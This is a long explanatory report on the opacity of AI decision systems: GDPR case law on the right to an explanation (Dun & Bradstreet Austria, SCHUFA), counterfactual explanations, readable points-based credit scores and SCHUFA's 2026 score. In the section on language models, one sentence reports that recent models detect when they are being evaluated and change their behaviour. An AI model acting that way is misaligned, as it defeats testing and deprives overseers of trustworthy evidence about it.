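# Transparency and explainability demands on opaque AI systems: binding rules, voluntary codes and the limits of interpretability methods

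## What makes an AI system opaque, and what regulators ask for

An AI system is opaque, or a "black box", when the people who need to understand how it gets from input to output cannot do so. Conventional software runs on rules that programmers write and other programmers can read. In machine learning, developers instead supply a large set of past examples, such as loans with a record of who repaid, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples well. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can work it out from the numbers.

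Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use opaque models to help make decisions about people. Governments have responded with laws, codes and negotiated commitments. Under some of these, lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were refused. Under others, developers are asked to publish how they tested a model, or only to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The demands differ partly because opacity has several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

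### Where opacity comes from

Much of the writing on AI opacity starts from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three forms of it. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, calls them intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

The simplest kind of opacity is concealment. COMPAS, a tool that some US courts consult at sentencing, uses criminal history and other personal details to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer treats the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS if it came with written warnings and was not the deciding factor, although the court could not check the method. The tool is an ordinary statistical model, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess it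 if given access. An order to disclose the method would remove most of this kind of opacity.

Technical illiteracy makes a system opaque to people who lack the training to understand it. A statistician may easily understand a formula that means nothing to a person it was used to reject. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) follows Burrell in holding that opacity depends on the user as well as on the system. Publishing the formula does not help such a person, who needs a plain-language explanation or an expert acting for them.

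Cognitive mismatch remains even when nothing is secret and the reader is an expert. Optimisation can relate thousands of quantities at once, in combinations that no person would recognise as reasons. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that a system that explains its outputs can relieve both illiteracy and mismatch, but that secrecy is harder to remove because the owner may want to keep it. The claim about mismatch was optimistic, and the main technical question behind explanation laws is how far it holds.

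An organisation that makes decisions with a model controls how opaque that model is, and a more readable one often performs nearly as well, as two law professors, Cofone and Strandburg, point out in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026). A bank that uses an unreadable model where a readable one would do has therefore chosen its opacity, much as if it had kept the formula secret. Some writers instead treat opacity from complexity as unavoidable. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025), for example, treats it as something to manage, and treats secrecy and poor documentation as things to remove. That is fair once the model exists.

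Organisations that deliberately keep a method secret usually offer one of two defences. One is that people would game the system if they knew how it worked. Cofone and Strandburg accept this only if four conditions hold: the model relies on loose proxies for the quality that matters, people can change those proxies, the change is easy enough to be worth making, and it improves their result without making them more deserving of it. For example, applicants cannot game their age because they cannot change it, and those who start paying on time after learning that missed payments count heavily are not gaming the system because they have become more deserving.

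The other defence is trade secrecy. Most industrial secrets do not last, because competitors can buy the product and take it apart. They cannot do this with a scoring system, whose results are spread among thousands of people who each see only their own. The secret can therefore last far longer than the developer needs to recover its investment. Some claims of secrecy may still be valid, but this is a good reason not to let the party that benefits from secrecy judge them.

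### Three systems, with everything published

Suppose that the operators of three systems each published everything they had: the model, the code and the data behind it.

The first operator is a lender that scores applicants with a points table. An applicant gets 30 points for five years in the same job and loses 40 for a missed payment in the past year, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 100. If the lender publishes the table, applicants can recompute their scores by simple addition, see which items kept them below 100 and work out what would have got them approved. A statistician with the data could also check whether a missed payment predicts default strongly enough to justify a 40-point deduction. Publishing the table would still not show applicants whether the lender's file on them is correct, or whether it is fair to count job tenure.

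The second lender uses decision trees. A single tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and a reader can trace one applicant's path through it. Developers get better predictions by combining several hundred trees and taking a majority vote or weighted sum of their outputs. With 300 trees, each six questions deep, one applicant's result combines 300 endpoints reached through 1,800 answers. If the lender published the full model, anyone with a computer could reproduce every decision exactly and test altered applications, but they still wouldn't have a short reason for any decision.

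Large collections of decision trees are hard to explain for mathematical as well as practical reasons. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares how much computation different kinds of explanation require for one tree and for many. A computer can quickly find the smallest set of details whose change could reverse the outcome of a single tree. For a large collection, the task is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case as the model grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Checking whether a given set of details is enough to fix the outcome, whatever the other details are, also goes from easy for one tree to intractable for many. Shrinking each tree does not remove the difficulty, but using only a few trees does. These results concern exact answers in the worst case, so they leave room for approximations,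 though an approximation may be wrong about the person who asked for the explanation.

The third system is a language model, which produces text by predicting one fragment after another through arithmetic on billions of numbers, called parameters. Several developers already publish their models' parameters, but reading 70 billion of them at one per second would take more than 2,200 years and reveal no written rules. Reading the training data is just as hopeless. Publication is still very useful to researchers, who can run the model, test it, alter it and study its internals. But how the model reached a particular answer remains obscure, often even to the people who built it, as the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) on its AI treaty acknowledges. Testing is also unreliable because recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. In Rost's judgment,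 full access to parameters and training logs does not solve this problem.

Even when no one can interpret how a model works, its developers can document what they optimised it to do, where the training data came from and whom they represent, how often the model errs for different groups, which uses it is unfit for, and who will monitor its performance after release. Cofone and Strandburg argue that much of this could be disclosed without revealing trade secrets or helping people cheat. But such documentation does not tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, which may be all they want to know.

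### What the words mean

Transparency, broadly, means disclosing information about an AI system, such as the fact that an organisation uses it, how its developers built it, how well it performs, or why it gave an output. Explainability is the narrower capacity to give a person an understandable account of why a system produced an output. Interpretability is the degree to which people can follow a model's internal workings, and the term is also used for research that tries to reveal them. *Transparent AI* (2025), by Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues at the Vector Institute in Toronto, reduces interpretability to the question of how a model functions internally, and explainability to the question of why it made a particular decision. The Council of Europe treats both as aspects of transparency, and qualifies its definition of explainability with "subject to technical feasibility".

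The three do not always occur together. A lender that keeps its points table secret has an interpretable model but no transparency. A language model's developer may provide substantial transparency by publishing a long account of the model's training and tests, yet still be unable to explain why a user got a particular answer.

Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns one decision and global if it concerns the whole model. A local explanation might be that two missed payments were the main reason an applicant was refused. A global explanation might be that missed payments weigh more than income, which may be true of the model but irrelevant to an applicant who never missed a payment.

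Before a system is used, people may receive notice that it will assess them, and the organisation that buys it may receive instructions and test results. No one can receive the reasons for a result until the system has produced it.

A points table is its own explanation, but for a black box, developers usually run a second method on the model's output to produce a post-hoc explanation, such as a number for each input's share in the result (feature attribution) or a statement of what would have changed the outcome (a counterfactual explanation). Post-hoc explanations can be clear and plausible but still lack faithfulness, the researchers' term for accuracy about what the model did. Ramachandram and colleagues advise developers to prefer readable models wherever performance allows, because post-hoc explanations can give people unwarranted confidence in an opaque system. They also note that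 many regulations call for transparency but few define a sufficient explanation.

### Why people want explanations, and which people

To contest a decision, a person needs the reasons for it in words they understand and in time to act. People can at least question and appeal a human official's bad judgment, but the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* describes conventional challenge as largely illusory against a biased algorithm that processes millions of decisions a day. Correcting an error may require less than a full explanation. For example, someone whose file lists another person's debt only needs to see the file.

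Detecting discrimination often requires data on outcomes for many people, sorted by group. The news organisation ProPublica used such data to find that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. It did not need the tool's secret formula, and no explanation of a single score could have shown the disparity. If a law requires explanations of individual decisions but not the disclosure of aggregate figures, much discrimination will therefore go undetected.

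Explanations also serve oversight, which means that someone can notice when a system is going wrong and overrule or stop it. They serve accountability too, which means that someone has to answer for the harm. For accountability, the useful record is often of who chose the data, who saw the test results and who approved the release, rather than of the model itself.

These purposes point to four audiences. The affected person, such as a refused borrower, mostly wants a local explanation after the event. The deployer, which uses the system, needs to know when to trust it, and often bought it from a provider, which developed it and put it on the market. A deployer's staff may need speed more than detail. Ramachandram and colleagues argue that for a radiologist with a stroke patient, a partial explanation that arrives at once is better than a complete one that arrives late. They also cite a 2023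 study by Han and colleagues in which laypeople's trust in an explanation rose with its faithfulness, while experts trusted explanations that matched what they already believed. If that holds generally, professional review of a system's reasons is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

An authority, such as a regulator or a court, can receive far more information than other audiences because it can inspect code and data in confidence. Independent auditors can do similar work, though it matters who pays them. Cofone and Strandburg call disclosure to the public the gold standard for accountability, but the public includes would-be cheats and competitors, so public disclosures tend to be the least detailed.

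### From statute to promise

Statutes, codes of practice and codes of conduct differ in what happens to a party that ignores them. A statute binds everyone within its scope, and breaking it can lead, for example, to a fine, a damages claim or an order to stop using the system. Signing a code of practice is optional, but a law recognises the code as a way to show compliance, as with the EU's code for general-purpose AI models. A company that doesn't sign must still meet its legal duties and show by other means that it does. No law requires a company to follow a code of conduct, and no authority enforces one as such. A company that ignores one mainly risks its reputation, unless it also breaks another law, for instance by misleading its customers.

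Treaties affect companies indirectly, since they bind states and leave the states to bind companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states and separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The convention includes a principle of transparency, but a state may carry it out through legislation, industry agreements or non-binding guidance, so companies could be obliged to follow it in some countries and only advised to in others. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, as Wahl notes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed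 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, with no date of entry into force.

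## Austria: a refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

Unlike a treaty, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has bound companies directly since 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed over whether that amounts to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law is final, held that it does. The judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose from a refused phone contract that would have cost ten euros a month.

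### The dispute in Vienna

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, known in the court papers as CK, because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The assessment came from Bisnode Austria, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells credit scores to other companies. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose the logic behind the assessment. D&B challenged the order in Austria's Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told CK.

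D&B had told CK very little. It had sent her a score and said that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. The score was also very good, which made no sense given that the operator had just turned her down as unable to pay ten euros a month.

In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had broken the GDPR because it had neither explained the score nor given adequate reasons for not doing so. The decision became final, but it did not specify what D&B had to hand over. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying D&B had done enough, although D&B had disclosed nothing more since losing the case. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to determine what D&B must do to comply with the 2019 decision and appointed an expert to help.

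The expert said CK should receive the personal data behind each factor in her score (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. With these she could recompute the score. To check that D&B had disclosed the formula it actually used, she would also need to compare her results with other people's. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the Advocate General's opinion advising the CJEU before it ruled, puts the number of comparable cases needed at 25 or more, with names included.

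The Vienna court recognised that this would expose other people's data and perhaps D&B's trade secrets. In February 2022 it asked the CJEU how detailed the information must be, whether the recipient must be able to verify it, and what should happen when verification would reveal legally protected information.

### Does the GDPR contain a right to an explanation?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a general ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their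 point of view and contest the decision.

Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also find out whether it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers and, "at least in those cases", obtain meaningful information about the logic, significance and likely consequences of the decisions.

Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71 of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the GDPR but creates no rights by itself. In 2017 Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that it contained no such right. They argued that legislators had deliberately left explanation out of Article 22, and that Article 15 required only a general description of how a system works. Selbst and Powles answered that information is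 meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights. Edwards and Veale thought that a right to an explanation would probably disappoint people hoping for one.

The CJEU agreed with those who found a right to an explanation in the GDPR, and its reasoning was close to Selbst and Powles's. It compared the regulation's language versions, some of which call for useful or relevant information and others for important information, and decided that these meanings complement one another. It then reasoned that the information is meant to let people contest a decision, which they cannot properly do without knowing the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) must therefore give them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them. A general account of credit scoring, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought sufficient, is not enough.

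### When a score counts as a decision

D&B could have raised a different objection, that the phone operator was the one that refused CK. The CJEU had already addressed this point in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, which has since replaced the score at issue. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

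The facts in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) resemble those in CK's case. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but claimed trade secrecy over the items it counted and their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and the lender, which had made one, generally would not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU avoided this gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The German court had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself an automated decision under Article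 22. The bureau therefore owes the explanation, and it may not produce such scores unless one of the exceptions applies.

The reasoning depends on the lender drawing "strongly" on the score. If the lender's staff really weigh the score against other evidence, Article 22 may not apply, and the right to an explanation becomes doubtful even though the score is just as opaque. Companies therefore have a reason to have a person review the score before an applicant is refused. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, can apply even when the decision is not fully automated.

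The CJEU had paused CK's case until the SCHUFA ruling, then asked the Vienna court whether it still needed an answer. The Vienna court still did, because the ruling had established who must explain a score but not how much of it they must explain.

### What D&B has to tell CK

According to the CJEU, a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that the person should understand how the company used that data.

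The word "actually" matters for CK because, if D&B gave the operator a different profile from the one it showed her, she is entitled to see the real one. D&B must then also explain why the real result differed from the flattering one it had attributed to equal weighting.

The CJEU ruled that a company cannot comply just by handing over a complex formula or algorithm, or by describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The company must still explain the decision when its model is complex. The second lender in the previous section, for example, could not satisfy the GDPR by publishing its 300 decision trees, and could not refuse to explain because they are hard to summarise. The judgment does not address models that no short account could describe accurately. Taken literally, it would stop companies from using such models for these decisions,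 but the CJEU did not rule that they must stop.

Advocate General Richard de la Tour had recommended a stricter standard in one respect. He agreed that companies need not disclose algorithms, but wanted them to describe the method, the criteria and their weighting in enough detail for the person to verify that these had led to the result. The CJEU adopted the right to an explanation from his opinion but left weighting and verification out of its answer. On accuracy, it pointed to the ordinary right of access to one's own data. That right lets CK discover that D&B has her date of birth wrong, but not that D&B has misdescribed how her date of birth affected her score. The omission is serious because her case began with an account that did not fit the result.

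### Who decides what is secret

Under Austrian data protection law, people generally had no right of access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Vienna court said that Austria's Supreme Court and most legal scholars regarded scoring algorithms as trade secrets. Together, the rule and this view would have let most scoring companies refuse most access requests.

The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule. Trade secrets and other people's privacy count, but a country may not decide in advance that they always outweigh the right to an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR's preamble, the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information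 at all.

The Vienna court itself raised a drawback of this procedure. A judge may see details that the person concerned does not, and that person then has to contest the decision with only a partial account. The procedure works better for the comparison cases, because a judge can check other people's scores against the formula without CK learning anything about them. Richard de la Tour also suggested that anonymised examples could help people understand their own results.

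The CJEU only interprets EU law, so it left the Vienna court to decide what D&B must give CK. The CJEU's interpretation binds other national courts that face the same issue.

### Explaining by saying what would have changed the result

Under the judgment, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such counterfactual explanations owe much to *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, a 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, two of whom had recently denied that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The three argued that statements such as "with a higher income you would have got the loan" could help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time, and that a company could produce them for any model by running altered applications through it.

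Suppose a scoring company gives every applicant 75 points to start with. It adds 2 points for each €100 of monthly income and 5 for each year at the current address. It deducts 20 for each bill paid late in the past year, and 25 if the applicant lives in a postcode where many people have defaulted. The phone operator requires 100 points. One applicant earns €2,000 a month, has lived for two years in a listed postcode and has paid one bill late in the past year. Her score is 75 + 40 + 10 − 20 − 25 = 80, so the operator refuses her. Any one of the following changes would have reversed the outcome.

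| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Monthly income of €3,000 instead of €2,000 | 100 |
| Six years at the address instead of two | 100 |
| No late bill instead of one | 100 |
| A postcode that is not on the list | 105 |

Combinations would work too, such as €500 more income and two more years at the address. All these statements are true, but they leave different impressions. If the company mentions only the late bill, the refusal seems to result from the applicant's own conduct. If it mentions the postcode, she learns that her neighbours' debts counted against her, which may give her grounds for a discrimination complaint.

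Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed searching for the altered application *x′* that is closest to the real application *x* and for which the model's output *f*(*x′*) is the desired result. To compare euros with years, they divided each change by the amount that the input typically varies between people. Suppose this is €800 for income, five years for time at an address and one bill for late bills. Leaving the postcode aside, the income change has a distance of 1,000 ÷ 800 = 1.25, the address change 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 and the late-bill change 1. The address change has the smallest distance, so it becomes the explanation.

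A company could just as reasonably measure variation among applicants under 30, who move more often. If their time at an address typically varies by only two years and the other figures stay the same, the address change has a length of 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the late bill becomes the explanation, even though the model, the applicant and the score are unchanged. The three researchers recognised that one decision has many counterfactuals and recommended giving people several different ones, but somebody still has to choose which ones to give. For large collections of decision trees, companies may also have to use approximations because of the limits Bassan and colleagues found.

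### Does the ruling make scoring more transparent?

Langenbucher and Bauer, two professors at Goethe University Frankfurt, doubt that the ruling helps consumers. In *Explaining credit scores* (2025), they argue that only the scoring company has the model, so only it can generate counterfactuals, and it has an interest in choosing those that make its decisions look good. Without access to the model, neither the consumer nor an outside observer can easily tell which counterfactuals the company left out.

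The judgment partly answers this by requiring an explanation from which people can understand which of their data the company used, so a reply that mentions the late bill but conceals the postcode should fail. The safest way to comply would be to list every input and say what changing each would have done. For a simple points table, that would nearly reveal the formula. The applicant in the example could work out from the four new scores that each year at an address adds 5 points and a listed postcode subtracts 25. A company with such a table would probably claim trade secrecy, and the matter would go to an authority or a court. The risk of revealing the formula is smaller with more complex models. Langenbucher and Bauer point out that explanations of single decisions do not usually allow anyone to reconstruct the whole system.

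They also object that the CJEU, by treating formulas as too complicated for consumers, has shut out the experts who could have read them on consumers' behalf. They are right about the effect but slightly unfair to the judgment. The court held that a formula alone is not enough, but it did not forbid companies to supply one along with an explanation, though few will do so voluntarily. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, including an algorithm, but someone normally has to complain first, and CK's experience suggests that the process can take a long time.

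The procedure for trade secrets may also help less than it appears to, because it covers the information that a company owes to the person, which generally doesn't include the formula. Richard de la Tour expected few conflicts with trade secrecy for this reason. A company could therefore argue that it need not show the formula even to the judge. Langenbucher and Bauer would prefer a neutral body, probably a public one, that could inspect models directly and issue standardised explanations on request. Such a body would deal with selective counterfactuals much better than the judgment does, although it would need staff and money.

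Their doubt is only partly justified. Since these rulings, a scoring company can no longer rely on telling people that it makes no decisions or that its methods are secret. But people still have few ways to check the reasons they receive. CK knew that something was wrong only because D&B's account contradicted the refusal. A more plausible account might have satisfied her even if it were false.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

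The EU may yet change the articles these rulings are based on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Commission said the package would save €5 billion by 2029. The Commission's original text would recast Article 22 as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed. Companies could rely on the exception for contracts even where a human could have made the decision. They could also refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data.

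People often use access requests for other purposes. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, notes that Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights as workers. Turki also reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

The governments of the member states agreed their position in October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Austria, Germany and Estonia voted against it, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rudl expected the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027, but that date now looks uncertain. The privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the package's privacy provisions in its *Ranking*, and in December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv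 reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split. Negotiations on a final text can begin only once Parliament has a position, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the institutions agree on a final text, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the CJEU has interpreted them.

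## Germany: a credit bureau replaces its opaque score

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA, the bureau in the CJEU's 2023 case, introduced a score that adds up points for twelve published criteria. People in Germany can now work out their own scores, whereas CK could not check D&B's account of hers. SCHUFA presents the change as voluntary. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, notes that commentators think the CJEU's rulings had made greater openness unavoidable.

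### From secret percentages to published points

SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, and some 11,000 companies use it, according to Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*. Under the old system, SCHUFA showed consumers a "basic score", given as a percentage, but calculated separate scores for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecommunications, retail and mail order. The basic score did not match these, so consumers could not tell from it what a lender saw.

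To produce the industry scores, SCHUFA drew on about 250 available data points and assigned people to statistical groups whose files had looked similar in the past. For a long time, outsiders did not know exactly how a score was calculated, Basic Thinking (2022) reported when SCHUFA released a simulator to explain its scoring. The simulator let users try more than 1,800 combinations of factors, according to The Paypers, but Basic Thinking found its explanation superficial.

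The new score runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA says individuals and companies now see the same figure. Consumers can look it up in a free account. SCHUFA calculates no score for minors, people with an unpaid default on file, or people it has too little information about.

### Adding up one consumer's score

Lena, an invented consumer, has had a bank account for ten years and has never defaulted on a bill. Eight months ago she moved to another city. Since then she has opened a second current account, and two online shops have checked her credit in different months. The table matches her details to SCHUFA's criteria. The point values come from SCHUFA's pages on each criterion, except those for credit lines, new instalment loans and remaining loan terms, which come from Jäger.

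| Criterion | Range | Lena | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Ten years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | No card | 24 |
| Age of current address | 0–94 | Eight months | 6 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | No credit line | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | One | 82 |
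| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | Never had one | 9 |
| Property loan | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | On record | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **706** |

According to Expatica, a website for people living abroad, a score of 642 counts as acceptable, 709 as good and 776 as outstanding. Lena's score of 706 is three points short of good. Without the second bank account, she would have 117 points on that line instead of 82, and a total of 741. With one fewer shop inquiry, her total would be 734. If she had only just settled a default, she would have 100 points on the first line and a total of 542.

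She can also work out how a future decision would change her score. If she takes out her first credit card now, she loses the 24 points that SCHUFA gives people without one, because a new card scores zero points for the first six months. The application also counts as a second banking inquiry, which takes off another 38 points and leaves her with 644. If she had applied for the card within 28 days of opening the account, SCHUFA would have counted the two events as one, and she would have 682.

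Lena can work out as many counterfactual explanations as she likes, so Langenbucher and Bauer's worry that a company could choose which ones to give does not arise here. She also doesn't need a feature attribution method such as SHAP, because the table gives the exact points. She only has to remember that one event, like the credit card, can affect several lines.

### Models that are readable from the start

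SCHUFA's score is interpretable by design. Developers restrict the form of such a model before fitting it to data, so that people can read the finished model directly. Short decision trees and short lists of if-then rules are other examples.

Developers often build points tables with a statistical method called logistic regression. They divide each input into bands, such as "less than seven months at this address", and use records of past borrowers to estimate a weight for each band. If *p* is the probability that a person repays, the model is

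ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ

where *b*₀ is a starting value and each other *b* is the weight of the band the person falls into on one criterion. The developers then rescale the weights and round them to whole points. They might, for instance, decide that 20 extra points should double the odds of repayment. If people with 600 points repay 16 times for every default, those with 620 should then repay 32 times.

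Because the points are added together, the second bank account lowers Lena's score by 35 points whatever her other details are. In a large collection of decision trees, the effect of the account could depend on everything else in her file. Adding points makes the score easy to follow but limits the patterns the model can capture. A recent move may signal risk for someone who has just taken out three loans but not for a graduate starting a first job. A points table gives both the same deduction unless its developers add a criterion that combines the move with other details, and each added criterion makes the table harder to read.

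The best-known argument for readable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that was always right would be equivalent to the model and make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation matches the model's output for 90 percent of people, it is wrong for the other 10 percent, who cannot tell that they are in that group.

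An explanation can also match a system's outputs while getting the reasons wrong. Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. The journalists fitted a simple model to the tool's scores and found that race helped to predict them. Rudin argues that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, in a more complicated way than the simple model could capture. Her objection does not affect ProPublica's finding about unequal error rates.

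Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes predict better on data that consist of meaningful, well-organised facts, as credit files do. Many different models often predict about equally well on such data, so there is a good chance that one of them is readable. As an alternative to COMPAS, she points to a three-rule model that predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. This is limited evidence that readable models can match the best black boxes, because COMPAS is wrong about one time in three and a better black box might have beaten both.

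*Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data. Several methods, including large collections of decision trees, predicted defaults significantly better than logistic regression. But in a 2018 competition, the US scoring company FICO asked for explanations of black boxes trained on home-equity loan data, and Rudin's group submitted a readable model instead. It was about as accurate as the black boxes the group had tried.

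Readable models thus lose little or no accuracy on credit data, but a lender cannot know the loss in advance. Even a small loss of accuracy can be expensive across millions of loans. Rudin proposes that organisations offering a black box should at least report how well readable alternatives perform, which seems a fair demand. She also concedes that good readable models take more work to build. The case for black boxes is much stronger for photographs and free text, where a single pixel or letter means little.

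Readable models do not necessarily help people catch mistakes either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate flat prices with a model's help. Those who saw how a simple model worked could predict its output better, but seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large errors, perhaps because the details distracted them.

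SCHUFA says that its new score still predicts well and that tests by corporate customers confirmed this. Huertas reports this claim but gives no error rates. According to SCHUFA, 83 percent of consumers stay in the same class, 9 percent move up and 8 percent move down, so the new score mostly agrees with the old one. Showing which score predicts better would require comparing both with later defaults.

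### Which score does the lender use?

Lena's 706 points matter only if the company she applies to uses the new score. SCHUFA says that when the new score launched, about 25 percent of the companies that had used the industry scores had switched, including only eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to be using it by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval, so SCHUFA is giving companies until the end of 2028 to switch. In the meantime, a bank may refuse a consumer on the basis of a different score from the one she has studied. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia told Jäger that the procedure remains opaque in this respect.

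People are also still in court over what SCHUFA told them in the past. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned rulings in four cases about SCHUFA's disclosures and sent the cases back to the court in Dresden (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

Even companies that have switched may see more than consumers do. The broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* investigated the new system and found, according to ntv's *Bericht* (2026), that SCHUFA works with credit scores that consumers cannot see. Companies can get additional credit data on request, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). SCHUFA denies being less transparent than it claims.

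Lenders also have their own models. Banks often check income and spending, which are not among the twelve criteria, and may combine them with the score using a secret formula. Huertas advises lenders to consider whether the twelve criteria are enough or whether they need other data or internal models. If many decide they need more, some of the opacity will move from the bureau to the banks, and Lena could recompute her score correctly and still not know why a bank refused her.

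### Understanding a score and accepting it

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, collected complaints about the new score from advice centres between March and May 2026. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published in June, states that these were especially striking cases and do not show how common such problems are. They still help distinguish the different things people object to.

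Some consumers' ratings dropped when SCHUFA changed systems, although their finances had not changed. When they asked SCHUFA why, they received general remarks or no answer. The points table shows how the new score is calculated but not the old one, so consumers cannot compare the two calculations to find the cause of the drop.

Others had trouble correcting their data. When one man asked SCHUFA to change the move-in date it used for his address, it asked him for an official certificate that he would have to pay for. People can at least see from the table how much such an error can lower their score. Someone wrongly listed as having moved in eight months ago instead of ten years ago loses 57 points.

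Many of the complaints, though, came from people who understood the criteria but thought they were wrong. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objected to his 695 points. A consumer in Hesse asked what a flat had to do with finances. A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA treated normal aspects of being young as risks. SCHUFA says that it does not use age, but up to 244 points depend on how long people have had a bank contract, a credit card and an address. SCHUFA also says that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a good or outstanding score.

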